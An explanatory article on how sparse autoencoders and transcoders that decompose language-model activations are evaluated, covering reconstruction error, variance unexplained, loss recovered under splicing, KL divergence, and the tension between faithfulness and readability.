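# Judging decompositions of neural network activations by their faithfulness to the model

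## What is being decomposed, and what it can be faithful to

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs. Much of this work starts from activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are usually hard to interpret individually. Researchers therefore look for decompositions, which are rules for rewriting the activations, or the computation between them, as a combination of simpler parts. Each learned part, called a feature, has an output direction and a strength on each token. A feature need not match a concept people would recognise.

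Researchers disagree about what makes a decomposition good. Some judge it by whether each feature stands for one clear concept, and others by its faithfulness, meaning whether the features together account for what the network represents and does.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets out the standard picture. A transformer turns each token into a vector and carries that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, with weights that the model computes afresh for each input. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector up into a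 wider space of neurons, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result back down. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

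### Superposition and the hope of clean features

Neurons are the obvious parts to interpret, and many early studies focused on them. They are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network can use those extra directions to encode more features. This causes some interference between features, which stays small as long as few are active at once. Each neuron then lies partly along many feature directions, so it looks polysemantic.

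Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. They add that the methods described below can return interpretable features from a network without superposition. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the network's own structure.

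If superposition holds, the remedy is to look for the directions instead of interpreting individual neurons. Ideally, each direction will be monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one concept.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few features chosen out of a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

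$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces the sparse code $z$, which has one entry per feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$) in those amounts. The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, started with 46,080 features for the 768 numbers in an activation of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Training minimises

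$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term sums the strengths of the active features and drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Researchers want a low number of active features per token, written L0, but that number has no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of strengths instead. This penalty makes features fire more weakly than they should, which is why some later designs cap the number of active features directly (top-k) or learn a firing threshold for each one (JumpReLU). An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so designers typically fix those columns at unit length.

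This loss has no term for concepts or for what the network does with $x$ afterwards. Researchers hope that sparsity will make features monosemantic, but *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) states that a sparse decomposition does not guarantee this. It also notes that SAE features have turned out to be remarkably readable compared with those of other unsupervised methods.

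A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on the input $x$ of an MLP layer to predict that layer's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

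where $z$ is again the vector of feature strengths. So an SAE describes what an activation holds at one place, and a transcoder takes over the step from one place to the next. The attraction is in tracing cause and effect. An SAE feature before an MLP layer influences one after it through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the size of the influence changes with the input. Between two transcoder features in different layers, the direct effect on the same token is the earlier feature's strength times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Anyone can read that number off the weights. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers, extend the idea.

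### Activation, output, mechanism

A decomposition can be faithful to the activation, meaning that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. It can also be faithful to the model's output, which researchers test by substituting the reconstruction for the original activation, running the remaining layers, and comparing the predictions. Or it can be faithful to the mechanism, meaning that it reaches the output by the same steps as the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measure this last property by perturbing the internals of the original model and its replacement and checking how similarly they respond. They stress that matching the model's activations and outputs exactly on a prompt does not guarantee that the mechanism is the same.

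An invented network small enough to check by hand shows how these can differ. Its activation has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. On each token $a$ is 0 or 20 at random, $b$ is 0 or 2 at random, and $c$ always equals $b$. The next layer does not use $a$ and outputs $b + c$, which is 0 or 4.

An SAE for this activation could have one feature, which fires when $a$ is 20, and a bias that fills in the average value of 1 for both $b$ and $c$. The variances of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 100, 1 and 1, and the SAE doesn't capture the variation in $b$ and $c$, so it leaves 2/102, or about 2 percent, of the variance unexplained. This is an excellent reconstruction of the activation, but splicing it into the network makes the output 2 on every token, which is never correct.

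A transcoder can instead replace the next layer, leaving the activation unchanged. In this example it has one feature, which reads $b$ and writes $2b$. Its output is exactly right on every token of ordinary data, even though the original layer computes $b + c$. The difference shows up when we intervene on the activation. If we set $c$ to 0 on a token where $b$ is 2, the original layer outputs 2 and the transcoder outputs 4.

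Something similar happens in real models. Braun and colleagues trained both ordinary and "end-to-end" SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6. The end-to-end SAEs were trained only to keep the network's final output distribution unchanged, still with a sparsity penalty. At equal sparsity, they raised the next-token loss less than half as much as the ordinary SAEs did. This suggests that the ordinary SAEs were using features on parts of the activation that matter little to the prediction, because reconstruction error weights mistakes by their size, which is a poor guide to their importance.

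Of two SAEs that each raised the model's loss by about 0.145, from 3.139, the end-to-end one needed 27.5 active features per token and the ordinary one 69.4. But the end-to-end SAE made the activations in the following layers differ much more from the original model's. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, as one would expect if many sets of features can produce the same output by different routes. Adding a penalty for changing the later activations largely fixed both problems, with a modest increase to 36.8 active features per token. Matching the later activations is good evidence that the model reaches its output by a similar route, but it isn't proof.

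### Which should come first, faithfulness or purity?

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three existing scores for purity and adds a fourth, which needs neither concept labels nor an outside embedding model. These scores measure only the features in a dictionary, so a missing feature cannot lower them. This is the main reason for putting faithfulness first. The lone SAE feature in the invented network is perfectly monosemantic, since it fires only when $a$ is 20. Someone relying on that feature alone would conclude that the network responds to $a$, when in fact the network ignores it.

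Barez and colleagues describe a "faithfulness–understandability gap": researchers often show that their explanations make sense to people but pay less attention to whether they match the model, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones. They propose scoring completeness, causal validity and human interpretability separately. Dunefsky and colleagues had already measured readability and fidelity separately, and neither result could have been inferred from the other. To judge readability, they inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. To judge fidelity, they replaced the MLP layer with the transcoder and measured the change in next-token loss.

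There is also a strong case against judging decompositions by faithfulness alone. The weights of a network are a perfectly faithful account of it, but nobody can read them, which is why people turned to decompositions. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability in machine learning, says that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), this conflict disappears only where the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Elsewhere it can be eased, for instance by explaining one prediction at a time. A researcher who cares only about error will end up with an exact account that no one can follow, which explains nothing.

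The remedy in *Explaining Explanations* is to judge a method along the whole curve from most readable to most complete, rather than at one point. For SAEs, this means varying $\lambda$ and plotting the results. The overview also reports a warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions, so the readable end of the curve will tend to look better than it is.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah (2025) argues that the harm an unfaithful decomposition does depends on what it models. He asks readers to hold the note's claims with low confidence, as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. An SAE models representation, so its features are only a basis, a set of directions for describing the activation. A poorly chosen basis may make the model's computation hard to follow, but "you won't be misled" if the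 features are monosemantic and explain the activations. A transcoder models computation. Its features can be monosemantic and its error low on the training data even when it uses a different mechanism from the model's, and it may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Olah admits that he underrated the importance of moving from modeling representation to modeling computation when the field took up transcoders in 2024.

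Olah compares a transcoder that matches the model's results by a different mechanism to a sorting algorithm, since many sorting algorithms reach the same sorted list by different steps. The comparison also suggests that the danger is limited. A transcoder replaces one step at a time and has to match the true result of that step, and two sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same program. Olah still builds a toy case in which a one-layer transcoder uses a different mechanism from the layer it copies.

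He is lenient towards SAEs only if their features explain the activations. The SAE in the invented network explains 98 percent of the variance, yet it would mislead anybody who relied on it. Even an SAE with no error would show what the activation contains, which may be more than the network uses. Braun and colleagues make this criticism, suspecting that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the computation.

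Olah divides the field's worries about SAEs and transcoders into mechanistic faithfulness (whether a transcoder captures the model's true mechanisms) and simplicity (whether it captures them in the simplest form). For example, a network might represent a quantity along a smooth curve, and a transcoder might approximate the curve accurately with many separate features. That account would be true but more complicated than necessary, which Olah thinks makes the model harder to understand. He worries more about faithfulness, because researchers can at least learn true things from a faithful transcoder.

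That partly answers the case for readability, since working harder to understand an accurate decomposition is better than being misled by a readable one. The answer is only partial because an accurate decomposition can be too hard to understand at all. If an accurate account of a single prediction takes millions of features, it helps no one until somebody finds a shorter version, which will also need checking for faithfulness.

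## Measuring reconstruction error

The simplest check on a decomposition is to compare its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the activation $x$ it is meant to match (for a transcoder, the MLP output it is trained to predict). This is easy to compute because it requires no concept labels and no run of the later layers, and most SAE papers report it in some form. But calculating the error involves several choices, and researchers make them differently enough that published figures often can't be compared.

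### From activations to one number

The researcher first picks a place to measure, usually the residual stream after some layer or the output of that layer's attention or MLP. Then they pick text, which should resemble the SAE's training text without being part of it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes Google's open suite of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) measured error on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its SAEs explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance on the first 10,000 sentences of their own training set. An SAE is likely to do somewhat better on that text than on new text.

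For $N$ tokens with activations $x_i$ and mean activation $\bar{x}$, the calculation is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is hard to interpret alone because activations differ so much in size. McDougall and colleagues note that activation norms vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on an image-generating transformer and divided the error by the variance because the size of MLP outputs varied by an order of magnitude between blocks. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the mean activation. Researchers also measure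 L0 on the same tokens.

Suppose that activations have a squared length of 100 after we subtract the mean, and that the squared reconstruction error is 10. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then 10 percent, but the error vector has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, about 32 percent of the centred activation's length of 10. An SAE that "explains 90 percent of the variance" therefore misses each activation by nearly a third of its centred length. Reducing the error to a tenth of that length would require an FVU of 1 percent.

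Papers also report several close relatives of FVU. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring or subtracting the mean. Skipping the centring can change the result a lot. If the mean activation in our example has a squared length of 300, the uncentred activations have an average squared length of 400, and the same reconstruction now looks four times better on the squared measure. Here is how it scores on each, assuming that the error is perpendicular to the centred reconstruction:

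| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Explained variance | 1 − FVU | 90% |
| Length of error relative to centred activation | √(10 / 100) | 32% |
| Squared error relative to uncentred activation | 10 / 400 | 2.5% |
| Length of error relative to uncentred activation | √(10 / 400) | 16% |
| Cosine similarity of centred activation and reconstruction | √(90 / 100) | 0.95 |

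The uncentred measures are more misleading. An SAE with no features can output the mean through its bias, and on this data it would score 25 percent on the uncentred squared measure but 100 percent on FVU. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it ignores errors in length. A reconstruction with exactly the right direction but half the right length has a cosine similarity of 1 and an FVU of 25 percent.

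### Choices that move the number

FVU adds up the error over all tokens before dividing, so tokens with very large activations count for much more. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens have a centred squared length of 100, the last has one of 10,000, and the SAE's squared error is 20 on each. The FVU is about 10 percent. Without the large token, it would be 20 percent. If the squared error on the large token were 5,000 instead, the FVU over all 100 tokens would be about 35 percent.

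In real models, the special token at the start of a text often has an unusually large activation, and a few dimensions may account for much of its size. McDougall and colleagues mask start, end and padding tokens when they measure error. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight metrics, also masks them, because the developers of some SAEs left these tokens out of training.

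Masking special tokens doesn't solve the whole problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the ordinary FVU of 44 released SAEs next to a "content" FVU, meant to take out the influence of extremely large activations. These are some of its results for Gemma Scope, the suite that preceded Gemma Scope 2, with about 16,000 features per SAE:

| Model and layer | L0 | FVU | Content FVU |
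|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 76.1 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 81.5 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 72.4 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 113.9 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 127.2 | 0.181 | 0.282 |

Layer 21 of the 9B model has the best SAE in this table by ordinary FVU but the worst by content FVU. The correction matters much less when comparing SAEs at the same layer. At layer 12 of the 2B model, content FVU is 1.246 times ordinary FVU at L0s of both 42 and 81.5. One would expect this constant ratio if both SAEs rebuilt the massive part of the activations almost perfectly and that part made up about a fifth of the variance. So ordinary FVU is probably fine for choosing between SAEs at one layer, but risky for comparing layers or models.

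Rescaling the activations can have a similar effect. Multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves FVU unchanged, but rescaling each token or dimension separately changes how much each one counts. *SharedSAE* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, computes FVU in the normalised space of the SAE encoder's input. Its single SAE for four blocks of the model had an FVU of 0.400, against 0.492 for separate SAEs of the same width on the same 500 prompts. That comparison is fair, but the 0.400 is not comparable with a language-model FVU computed on raw activations.

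The sparsity penalty also raises FVU by making features fire too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. Take a single feature with a direction of unit length, and suppose that the activation contains an amount $a$ of it. The SAE picks the strength $z$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or $z = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, an amount of 10 comes out as 9 and an amount of 2 comes out as 1. The SAE found the right feature both times and still made a squared error of 1, which is 1 percent of the stronger signal and 25 percent of the weaker one. An SAE with an L1 penalty can therefore have good feature directions and a mediocre FVU. Top-k and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid this, since they separate the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. To see whether shrinkage is to blame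 for a poor score, researchers can check the relative reconstruction bias, which the SAEBench code also reports. This is the number by which one would have to divide the reconstructions to fit the activations best, so a value below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small.

Bigger dictionaries usually have lower error. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstructed the residual stream of their 1-billion-parameter model better at a given L0, though width had little effect on automated interpretability scores. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

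### The curve of error against sparsity

Error usually falls as the SAE uses more features, so FVU is hard to interpret without L0. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karvonen and colleagues use as a baseline, is the extreme case. It rewrites activations along perpendicular directions ordered by variance. With all its components, PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all the components are active on every token, so L0 is about the number of dimensions in the activation.

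Researchers therefore fix the dictionary size, train several SAEs at different sparsity settings, and plot error against L0. At a given L0, the method with the lower curve is better. The two SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B come from the same suite, but one has an FVU of 0.245 with 42 active features and the other has an FVU of 0.206 with 81.5. The gap in FVU mostly reflects how many features each may use. If the two SAEs had come from competing methods, the lower FVU alone would not have shown that the second was better designed.

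Matching L0 takes some care because a top-k SAE has its L0 set in advance, whereas an SAE with a sparsity penalty reaches whatever L0 the penalty produces. L0 also depends on the text. A Gemma Scope SAE labelled with an L0 of 100 had an L0 of 113.9 on the text used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, along with baselines trained the same way, so that differences in sparsity aren't mistaken for differences between methods.

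One comparison of seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B measured fidelity by how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Below an L0 of about 100, the designs differed clearly. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, did best, and the original ReLU design did worst. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences disappeared. So the result of comparing two designs at a single L0 could depend on the L0 chosen, with a clear winner at 50 and a tie at 200.

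L0 can also leave out part of what a decomposition uses. Some Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have a skip connection, a learned linear map from the input to the output that runs alongside the features. McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers FVU at a given L0. But L0 doesn't count the skip connection, which does part of the reconstruction, so the comparison with an ordinary transcoder isn't entirely equal, even if the linear map accurately describes part of what the MLP does.

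Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, did slightly worse than the leading designs on the curve but much better on tests of whether features separate distinct concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial data where they knew the right features, that even the SAE at the best point on the curve can have the wrong ones.

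### Typical values, and why they rarely match

Open SAEs for language models often leave 10 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The fraction is 0.18 to 0.25 for the Gemma Scope SAEs in the table and 0.1 to 0.2 for the grammatical-number SAEs on their training text. For newer suites, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports reconstruction errors of about 14 percent for Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on two Gemma 3 models and about 34 percent for a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 31 of Qwen3-8B. If those percentages are FVUs, the error vectors are about 37 and 58 percent as long as the centred activations. If they are relative lengths, the squared errors are only about 2 and 12 percent of the squared activation lengths.

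The Qwen-Scope SAE's higher error also doesn't show that it is a worse SAE, because the SAEs describe different models at different layers. Dictionary size can't explain the error, since the Qwen-Scope SAE has 65,536 features with 100 active and the Gemma SAEs have 16,384. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers L0 settings of 50 and 100 on the residual stream, almost entirely for base models, while the Gemma SAEs in the triage work are for instruction-tuned ones. Training text varies too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open suites, three of which were trained on proprietary data, so outsiders can't measure all five on their training text.

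Reported FVUs for the same model can differ widely. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports FVUs from 0.01 to 0.18 across the layers of what appears to be Gemma-2-2B, with the lowest values, 0.01 to 0.03, at layers 20 to 24. The Gemma Scope SAE at layer 22 in the table has an L0 of 72 and an FVU of 0.248. The lower figures seem to come from SAEs with an L0 of about 105, but raising L0 from 38 to 72 at layer 22 only lowers the FVU from 0.290 to 0.248, so sparsity accounts for little of the roughly tenfold gap. Differences in the text, the tokens included or the normalisation seem more likely. It is better to compare two SAEs by measuring both on the same text with the same code.

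### Error weighted by length

A more basic problem is that squared error, even when measured perfectly, depends only on a mistake's length, regardless of how the model uses that part of the activation, as the invented network showed. McDougall and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real models. FVU was roughly the same for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but substituting the reconstruction consistently raised the model's loss more at the residual stream. This may be because nearly everything later layers receive passes through the residual stream, while an attention or MLP output is just one of the terms added to it.

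If the squared error is exactly zero, every later computation is unchanged on any task, and we don't need to rely on any other score. But when some error is unavoidable, we can't tell from the squared error which information was lost.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes to measure this directly, by asking which linear readouts survive compression. A linear readout predicts some quantity, such as whether the text is in French, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ hold the target value for each one. The predictions of the best readout are $K_X y$, where

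$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights (a ridge penalty, unrelated to the sparsity penalty in an SAE). We then fit a fresh readout to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ and compare the two sets of predictions:

$$d(y) = \|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y\|_2^2$$

Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error, L0 and average distortion over all targets, and still preserve different readouts. The proof uses two-dimensional activations, with one reconstruction wrong in the first coordinate and the other wrong by the same amount in the second.

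The new score also changes the penalty for dropping a direction. In a simplified setting without sparsity, dropping a direction with total squared size $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error, but adds only $\left(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\lambda)\right)^2$ to the readout distortion, an amount that never exceeds 1. If $n\lambda = 1$, dropping directions with $\sigma^2$ of 100 and 10 adds 0.98 and 0.83 to the distortion. Once a readout can use a direction reliably, making that direction larger barely increases the penalty for dropping it. Larger directions still carry larger penalties, so in this setting minimizing the new score keeps the same directions as minimizing squared error, unless the researcher gives some targets more weight.

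The training objective adds readout distortion, estimated on random targets, to the usual squared error. Deshpande keeps the squared error because readout distortion is zero for any rotated copy of the activations. A refitted readout can undo the rotation, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't.

To test the idea, Deshpande trained SAEs with 16,384 features, about 32 of them active per token, on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Deshpande first ran a sweep to choose the smallest weight on the new term that cut readout distortion by at least 10 percent while keeping squared error within 1 percent of an ordinary SAE's. Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. Each pair had one ordinary SAE and one with the new term. Both started from the same weights and trained on the same tokens in the same order. On held-out activations, the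 new SAEs had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less readout distortion and slightly lower squared error. The new SAE was clearly better on 67 to 69 percent of the random targets, and the ordinary one on 9 to 10 percent.

This is fairly convincing evidence that SAEs with similar error and L0 can differ in what they preserve. It is weaker evidence that readout distortion is a better score, because the experiment covers one layer of one small model and uses random targets rather than concepts anybody cares about. When Deshpande put the new SAEs' reconstructions back into GPT-2, the output distribution on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the ordinary SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, so preserving more readouts on average didn't protect the ones this task depended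 on. In a separate pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes that could use only five features were slightly worse at detecting labelled concepts with the new SAE.

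## Measuring the loss recovered when activations are replaced

Squared error doesn't measure how much a reconstruction error affects the model's output, so researchers also replace the activation with its reconstruction, which they call splicing, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes the resulting increase in loss as the main way the field evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

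### The splice test

For an SAE on the residual stream after some layer, the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on held-out text and record its average next-token loss. This is the clean loss.
2. Run it again on the same text. At the chosen layer, pass each token's activation through the SAE, substitute the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers compute from there with their weights unchanged. This gives the spliced loss.
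3. Run it a third time with the activation deleted, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over the text. This gives the ablated loss.
4. Work out how much of the gap between the ablated and clean losses the reconstruction closes:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 1 means the splice left the average loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction was no better than removing the activations. The test for a transcoder is the same, except that the transcoder's prediction replaces the MLP layer's output.

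The third run is useful because some attention and MLP layers hardly affect the predictions, so even a useless SAE for one of them would raise the loss only slightly. Dividing by the increase in loss from deleting the activation corrects for this, but it can also make a bad reconstruction look good.

### How the baseline changes the score

Suppose that the clean loss is 2.0 and the spliced loss is 2.2. Losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.2 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 18 percent less probability, taking a geometric average. The score depends on what we compare this with:

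| Baseline | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, with a loss of 12 | (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2) | 98% |
| Mean ablation, with a loss of 5 | (5 − 2.2) / (5 − 2) | 93% |
| The clean loss itself | 1 − (2.2 − 2) / 2 | 90% |

Splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 nats in every row. Zero ablation gives the highest score because deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about the text so far. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. When the baseline loss is that high, even a poor reconstruction scores well. A spliced loss of 3.0, an increase five times as large, would still count as 90 percent recovered.

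Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to zero ablation for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They reported in a footnote that their largest SAE, with 16 million features for GPT-4's residual stream, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by that measure.

The score can also make a small increase in loss look bad. If deleting one MLP layer's output raises the loss only from 2.00 to 2.10, and splicing in a transcoder raises it to 2.02, the score is 80 percent. That looks much worse than 98 percent, although the increase in loss is a tenth as large. So loss recovered isn't comparable between the residual stream and a single layer's output, or between models whose loss rises by different amounts under ablation.

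Papers also use the same name for different scores. Mendoza-Smith uses the zero-ablation formula, but the main result for Qwen2.5-3B is that a compressed SAE keeps 84 percent of the loss recovered by a full-sized one, which is a ratio of two loss-recovered scores. A research log from early 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, uses the calculation in the last row of the table and warns readers not to compare its scores with the usual ones. The simplest remedy is to publish the clean, spliced and ablated losses, since anyone can calculate all these scores from them.

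### Loss, KL divergence and top-1 agreement

The raw loss increase, $L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}$, avoids the choice of baseline. But loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it misses changes in how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If the splice swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, the loss doesn't change.

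Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. If $P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the spliced model's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example, it is $0.4 \ln 4 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.42$ nats. KL divergence can be read as the average loss increase on text that the original model would write. Unlike KL divergence, the ordinary loss increase can be negative, because it is an average over text that people wrote and the splice may correct some of the model's mistakes on that text.

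*ScopeSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE whose reconstructions make the model predict text better than its original activations do, which would count as more than 100 percent of the loss recovered. However, its KL divergence is about four and a half times that of a top-k SAE with the same number of active features. The paper attributes this to better predictions rather than bad reconstruction, because the SAE drops parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token and away from the original model's distribution. That may be right, but it's a poor defence if the goal is faithfulness, because a model's mistakes are part of its behaviour and a decomposition that removes them no longer describes the model.

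Top-1 agreement is the fraction of tokens on which the original and spliced models have the same most likely next token. It's the easiest measure to understand but also the crudest. In the example with the swapped wrong tokens, the models agree perfectly. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the spliced model reverses them, the models disagree, even though the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats.

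*Breaking the Block* (2025) recommends KL divergence over loss because KL divergence penalizes any deviation in the full output. A reader of a 2024 post that made the same recommendation questioned whether we want SAEs to be that faithful, since small changes among tokens that are all wrong may just be noise that an explanation should ignore. The post's author replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability, which is true because each term is multiplied by $P(t)$. The reader also granted that a model's confident mistakes might be worth explaining, and loss is bad at detecting changes in those.

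The measures often agree when the damage is large. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), the KL divergence falls from 12.1 bits for an SAE at layer 4 to 1.1 bits at layer 30, and top-1 agreement rises from 0.8 to 67 percent. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.) Even at layer 30, the spliced model's most likely next token differs from the original model's a third of the time. A bad result at an early layer could mean that the SAE is poor, or that later layers amplify a small error. The paper distinguishes these explanations by running the original activation and its reconstruction forward together and measuring how far they diverge after each block.

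KL divergence is also hard to compare between papers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) divides it by the KL divergence under zero ablation and subtracts the result from 1, so a very poor baseline inflates this score in the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes KL divergence over only the 100 most likely tokens, at one position in each prompt. That makes sense for explaining a particular prediction, but the figures aren't comparable with an average over every token of ordinary text.

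### Loss in units of training compute

None of these measures makes it obvious whether an increase of 0.2 nats is large. Gao and colleagues suggested comparing the spliced model with smaller models. Language models of the same design improve quite predictably with more training computation, so we can estimate what fraction of the original model's training computation it would take to train a model whose ordinary loss equals the spliced model's loss.

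"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation. The resulting loss is equivalent to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

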